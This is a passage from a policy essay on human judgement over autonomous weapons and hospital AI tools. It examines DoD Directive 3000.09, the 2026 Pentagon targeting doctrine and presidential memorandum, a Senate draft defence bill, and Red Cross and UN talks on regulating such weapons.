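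Watching a weapon is harder because it may be out of sight. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers work with simulated robots in virtual reality. Some said that human control mattered but that they didn't want to have to approve many of the robot's actions. Participants felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. Eight people's impressions in a simulator are limited evidence, but anyone who operates a weapon by radio may have the same problem.

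If a weapon is out of contact, people can stop it only through a mechanism they built in before launch. The radar weapon's 30-minute limit is such a mechanism if the weapon disarms itself when the time runs out. The limit restricts how much harm a fault can do, even if nobody notices the fault. A time limit that lets a weapon search a city all day protects people far less.

### Putting things right afterwards

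Audits can find mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. A hospital that kept good records can find every scan that a faulty version of the software cleared and call those patients back. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital committee that limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients after seeing a pattern of errors. This benefits later patients, though earlier ones may already have come to harm.

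Records are useful only if someone can understand them. Devitt suggests that an autonomous vessel could condense its log by skipping uneventful hours and highlighting changes, ambiguous events and any use of force. That would help a commander review a three-month patrol. But a log filtered by software may omit the software's own mistakes, so the full record should stay available.

In war, audits also depend on finding out who the dead were. The attacking army may not be able to visit the site, and witnesses may not know whom to contact. If the army counts everyone its weapon kills as a fighter, its records will show no mistakes, and engineers will have nothing to correct. A proper audit needs evidence from outside the system, such as hospital records, interviews with families or an investigation by another organisation.

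### What each kind of judgement preserves

The reasons for keeping people in important decisions include the right to an explanation and appeal, the legitimacy of power, human skill, and the ability to undo mistakes. For weapons, they also include objections about responsibility, dignity and mercy.

| When people exercise judgement | Hospital recall software | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Patients and regulators can examine the rules, but radiologists get no practice | A commander answers for the order, and has considered the people at risk if the order is narrow |
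| In uncertain cases | Radiologists get practice, but only with the cases passed to them | An operator can show mercy, but only if the weapon asks |
| While it runs | Staff can stop a fault from reaching more patients | Operators can prevent further killings while they have a link |
| Afterwards | Patients can get an explanation and sometimes treatment | Families may get the truth and compensation |

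A hospital can do all four, and together they cover most of the reasons for having a doctor decide each case. Radiologists can also read a random sample of scans without the software to stay in practice. The main case these measures don't cover is a patient whose bleed the software misses with high confidence, because an explanation may come too late to save the patient. If recalling more patients would prevent such deaths, the hospital can lower the threshold for recall.

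An army can't rely as much on correcting decisions afterwards, because the people its weapon kills can't appeal or recover. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to examine the rules beforehand. Commanders can practise writing directives in simulation, but if Vallor is right that people learn courage and moral judgement only in real situations, this practice won't fully replace the experience they lose.

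Most of the human judgement therefore has to go into the earlier order. With the radar weapon, much of it can, because the commander knows which ship is at risk and can answer for attacking it. But the commander has no chance to notice something unexpected at the last moment, like Orwell's enemy holding up his trousers. In the case of the man with a rifle in the city, whoever gives the order decides little more than that he may die if he matches a description. Investigators might later establish that he was a police officer, and the army might compensate his family, but nobody would have asked who he was before the weapon killed him.

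## What do governments require of human control over weapons?

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though American officials often say that a person is always in the loop when their forces use AI. The treaty that most campaigners want wouldn't require such approval either. Governments disagree mainly about which weapons may attack without approval and whether the limits on them should be legally binding.

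### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updates a 2012 directive. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. By these definitions, the Ukrainian drone that dived at a warehouse its pilot had picked is semi-autonomous, and the Harpy, which searches for any enemy radar, is autonomous.

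Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not necessarily require someone to judge each attack. The primer quotes an American government paper from 2018, which calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations.

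A commander can therefore exercise the required judgement by authorising attacks before launch. An autonomous weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area. A weapon that spends a day searching a city for armed men and attacking them could meet this rule if its commander intended that, although the law of war or the directive's other requirements might prohibit it.

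Arms Control Today pointed out that the 2023 version, like the original, never clarifies what level of judgement is appropriate. Some flexibility makes sense because a ship's gun and a drone over a town need different kinds of control, but it is hard to show that anyone has broken a standard this flexible.

The directive is more specific about procedure. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before the armed forces use them. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, it needs a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any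 waiver.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the directive's 2023 update, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). In 2026, however, another official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this, and its definition of an autonomous weapon would make little sense if it did. The official may have been describing current practice, since there are no reports of the United States deploying a fully autonomous weapon for attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

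### How the directive treats missile defence

The most important exemption from the senior review is for autonomous weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against attacks that are "time-critical" or that could overwhelm its defences by numbers. An operator must supervise these weapons, and they may select only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.

These conditions closely match the argument for letting a ship's gun fire automatically at incoming missiles. The exemption makes that argument part of policy, so the Pentagon's most senior officials do not have to consider each new weapon of this kind. Each weapon still needs testing, a legal review and trained operators.

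A supervised weapon must let its operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but that could still be after the first mistaken shot. The restriction to materiel doesn't keep people out of danger either, because aircraft are materiel and usually have crews. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had two men aboard.

A further exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The argument from missile defence is weaker here because no sailor's life depends on a fast shot. A drone boat that fires too soon may kill a fishing crew, while waiting too long may mean losing the boat. Automatic defence might still be worthwhile for an expensive vessel far from other traffic.

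The directive doesn't forbid weapons that search for something to attack, but it doesn't exempt them from review, so their supporters have to convince senior officials. Putting the burden of proof on supporters is sensible if the officials insist on good evidence.

### A formation of tanks that has scattered

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review, so whether a weapon needs that review can depend on what counts as a specific group of targets. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones go looking for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that an operator selected.

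At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in those 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. A tank that was in open country when the commander approved the attack may now be parked beside a farmhouse. The drones may also find a tank that was never part of the formation. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to explain how the definition applies in such cases.

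A weapon's category can also depend on how people choose to use it. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can apparently carry out a whole attack alone. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still decided whether to attack each target. The directive partly addresses this. A weapon is exempt from review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode meant for autonomous use. Commanders also need approval before they modify a weapon to act autonomously, but in a war, changing the software may be much quicker than getting approval.

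The directive covers only weapon systems, which probably leaves out much of the software that proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should include any software that can select targets and direct weapons against them without an operator. The paper calls for American forces to start experimenting with autonomy sooner, not for restraint. Its definition would still exclude a program like Lavender, because people approved the targets.

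### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets but did not tell the public. Bloomberg News obtained the document and reported on it in June. The doctrine says that a person initiates actions in current systems. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and progress by America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

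The chapter doesn't authorise any such weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and says commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. In response to the article, a Pentagon official said the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true today even if the Pentagon expects its AI to do so in the future.

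The doctrine justifies full autonomy by the speed of future warfare, which is a much broader reason than the one behind the missile-defence exemption. A ship's gun has to stop a particular missile that will arrive within seconds. The speed of future warfare could be a reason to automate almost any attack, including one where the attacker has hours to choose the moment. If that reason is enough, the exemption's limits on place and target serve little purpose.

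### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which an operator can do without approving anything beforehand. The memorandum doesn't specify how much human judgement the updated directive should require.

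A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) worries about friendly fire, civilian deaths and sabotage. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in a country that hosts American forces, hoping the host would close its bases to them. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less concerned, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write into law that people have the central role in decisions to use force.

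The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a revised directive, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished one. It could have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but it would have had to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

The Pentagon is building a new four-star command for drones and robots, which would use many of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027.

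Oversight has moved more slowly. The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, but the Government Accountability Office found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled only three of its ten posts in February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

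### The Senate's draft defence bill

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer rewrite those rules without Congress. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

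The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS observes, doesn't explain what that judgment would look like. Its requirement for supervision could matter more. Read strictly, it would rule out a drone that searches for targets after losing contact with its operator. If the requirement only means that the weapon must accept commands when the link works, an army could send the same drone into an area where it knew the link would fail.

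The House version is less demanding. It would tell the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but let it decide more of the details.

In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the bill would support the new command, which suggests that lawmakers were still negotiating. It isn't clear whether Congress has since passed the bill, or whether the rules on human judgement are still in it.

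### What the Red Cross wants to ban

International talks on autonomous weapons have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that all the others support.

The leading proposal is to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban those that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reports. For other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross has proposed since 2021 that states limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use, and ensure that people can supervise the weapons and intervene in time.

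A gun that shoots down missiles could satisfy these rules. A weapon that attacks one type of warship radar in an empty stretch of sea for half an hour probably could too. A weapon that searches for and attacks armed men in a city would be illegal, however accurate it was.

Under the Red Cross's proposal, a weapon that targets tanks would face restrictions but not a ban, although it also kills the people inside them. This distinction between targeting objects and targeting people makes sense if the main worry is mistakes, since a tank is always a military object and a man with a rifle may be a farmer. It makes less sense if the worry is dignity, because being killed by a machine is no more dignified for a soldier inside a tank than for one outside it. The proposal may be a reasonable compromise between the two concerns, and armies might accept it.

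Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also want to ban some of these weapons and regulate others. Before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, they asked governments to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the talks would otherwise keep stalling while armies deploy the weapons.

### Two more years of talks

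In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be legally binding. The Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November, didn't settle that question. It gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an "instrument" on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. They are due to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, according to Anews.

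UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

Nakamitsu has a point, because after more than a decade of discussion, governments have agreed to develop a text. But a non-binding declaration would also fulfil the mandate, and any member can block a binding protocol in 2028. The new American command is due to start work about a year before then, so the experts may be writing rules for weapons that armies already depend on.

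### What the governments say they want

The United States doesn't support a ban. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automating the selection and attack of targets can make weapons more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This resembles Arkin's argument for robots that behave better than soldiers, and it has the same weakness. Software can improve accuracy while a person still decides whom to attack.

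Russia has argued in the talks that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and needs no additions. It also thinks each state should decide what form human control takes, and that direct control isn't the only option. At the Review Conference, the United States and Russia reportedly opposed immediately starting negotiations on binding rules.

Other governments want firmer commitments. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Stop Killer Robots says more than 95 countries supported a treaty at the Review Conference. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument.

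The wording of these positions doesn't show how far apart the governments are. The Cove reports that British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through whatever involvement suits the context. Philosophers have shown that control can be meaningful without a person approving each attack, so a government could adopt the campaigners' phrase and keep most of the freedom that the American directive allows.

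A binding treaty would be harder to abandon than a US directive. Trump needed only a memorandum to order a new directive, and the next president can do the same. If an army keeps human approval, a treaty could also reassure it that its enemies have promised to do so too. One objection is that law-abiding states would accept limits that others secretly ignored.

If the convention fails in 2028, supporters could turn to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Governments also went outside the convention in the 1990s to negotiate the ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and they might well stay out of a new one.

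### How far these rules fall short of comprehensive supervision

None of these texts requires all the time, information and authority that comprehensive supervision needs.

| Text | Time to judge | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No minimum | A clear display and feedback on the weapon's status | Operators can switch functions off |
| 2026 memorandum | No minimum | People can monitor the system | They can correct it as needed |
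| Senate draft, as Liang describes it | No minimum mentioned | Monitoring data and records of target selection | Operators can stop the weapon or take manual control |
| Red Cross proposal | Enough to intervene | Enough to supervise effectively | People can intervene and switch the weapon off |

The directive's display requirements mostly concern the weapon itself, so an operator might see that it is working properly without knowing anything about the people in its path.

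The Red Cross proposal comes closest in one respect, because its ban on weapons that target people autonomously would require a person to select every human target. But the ban wouldn't guarantee that this person took longer than the 20 seconds reported from Gaza, or saw any evidence.

The Senate's draft would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, with no exception for urgency. This decision can be urgent too, since a president who is told of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond, but the senators considered a mistaken launch too terrible to leave to a machine. Under their rule a person would always make the decision, though with no more time to make it.
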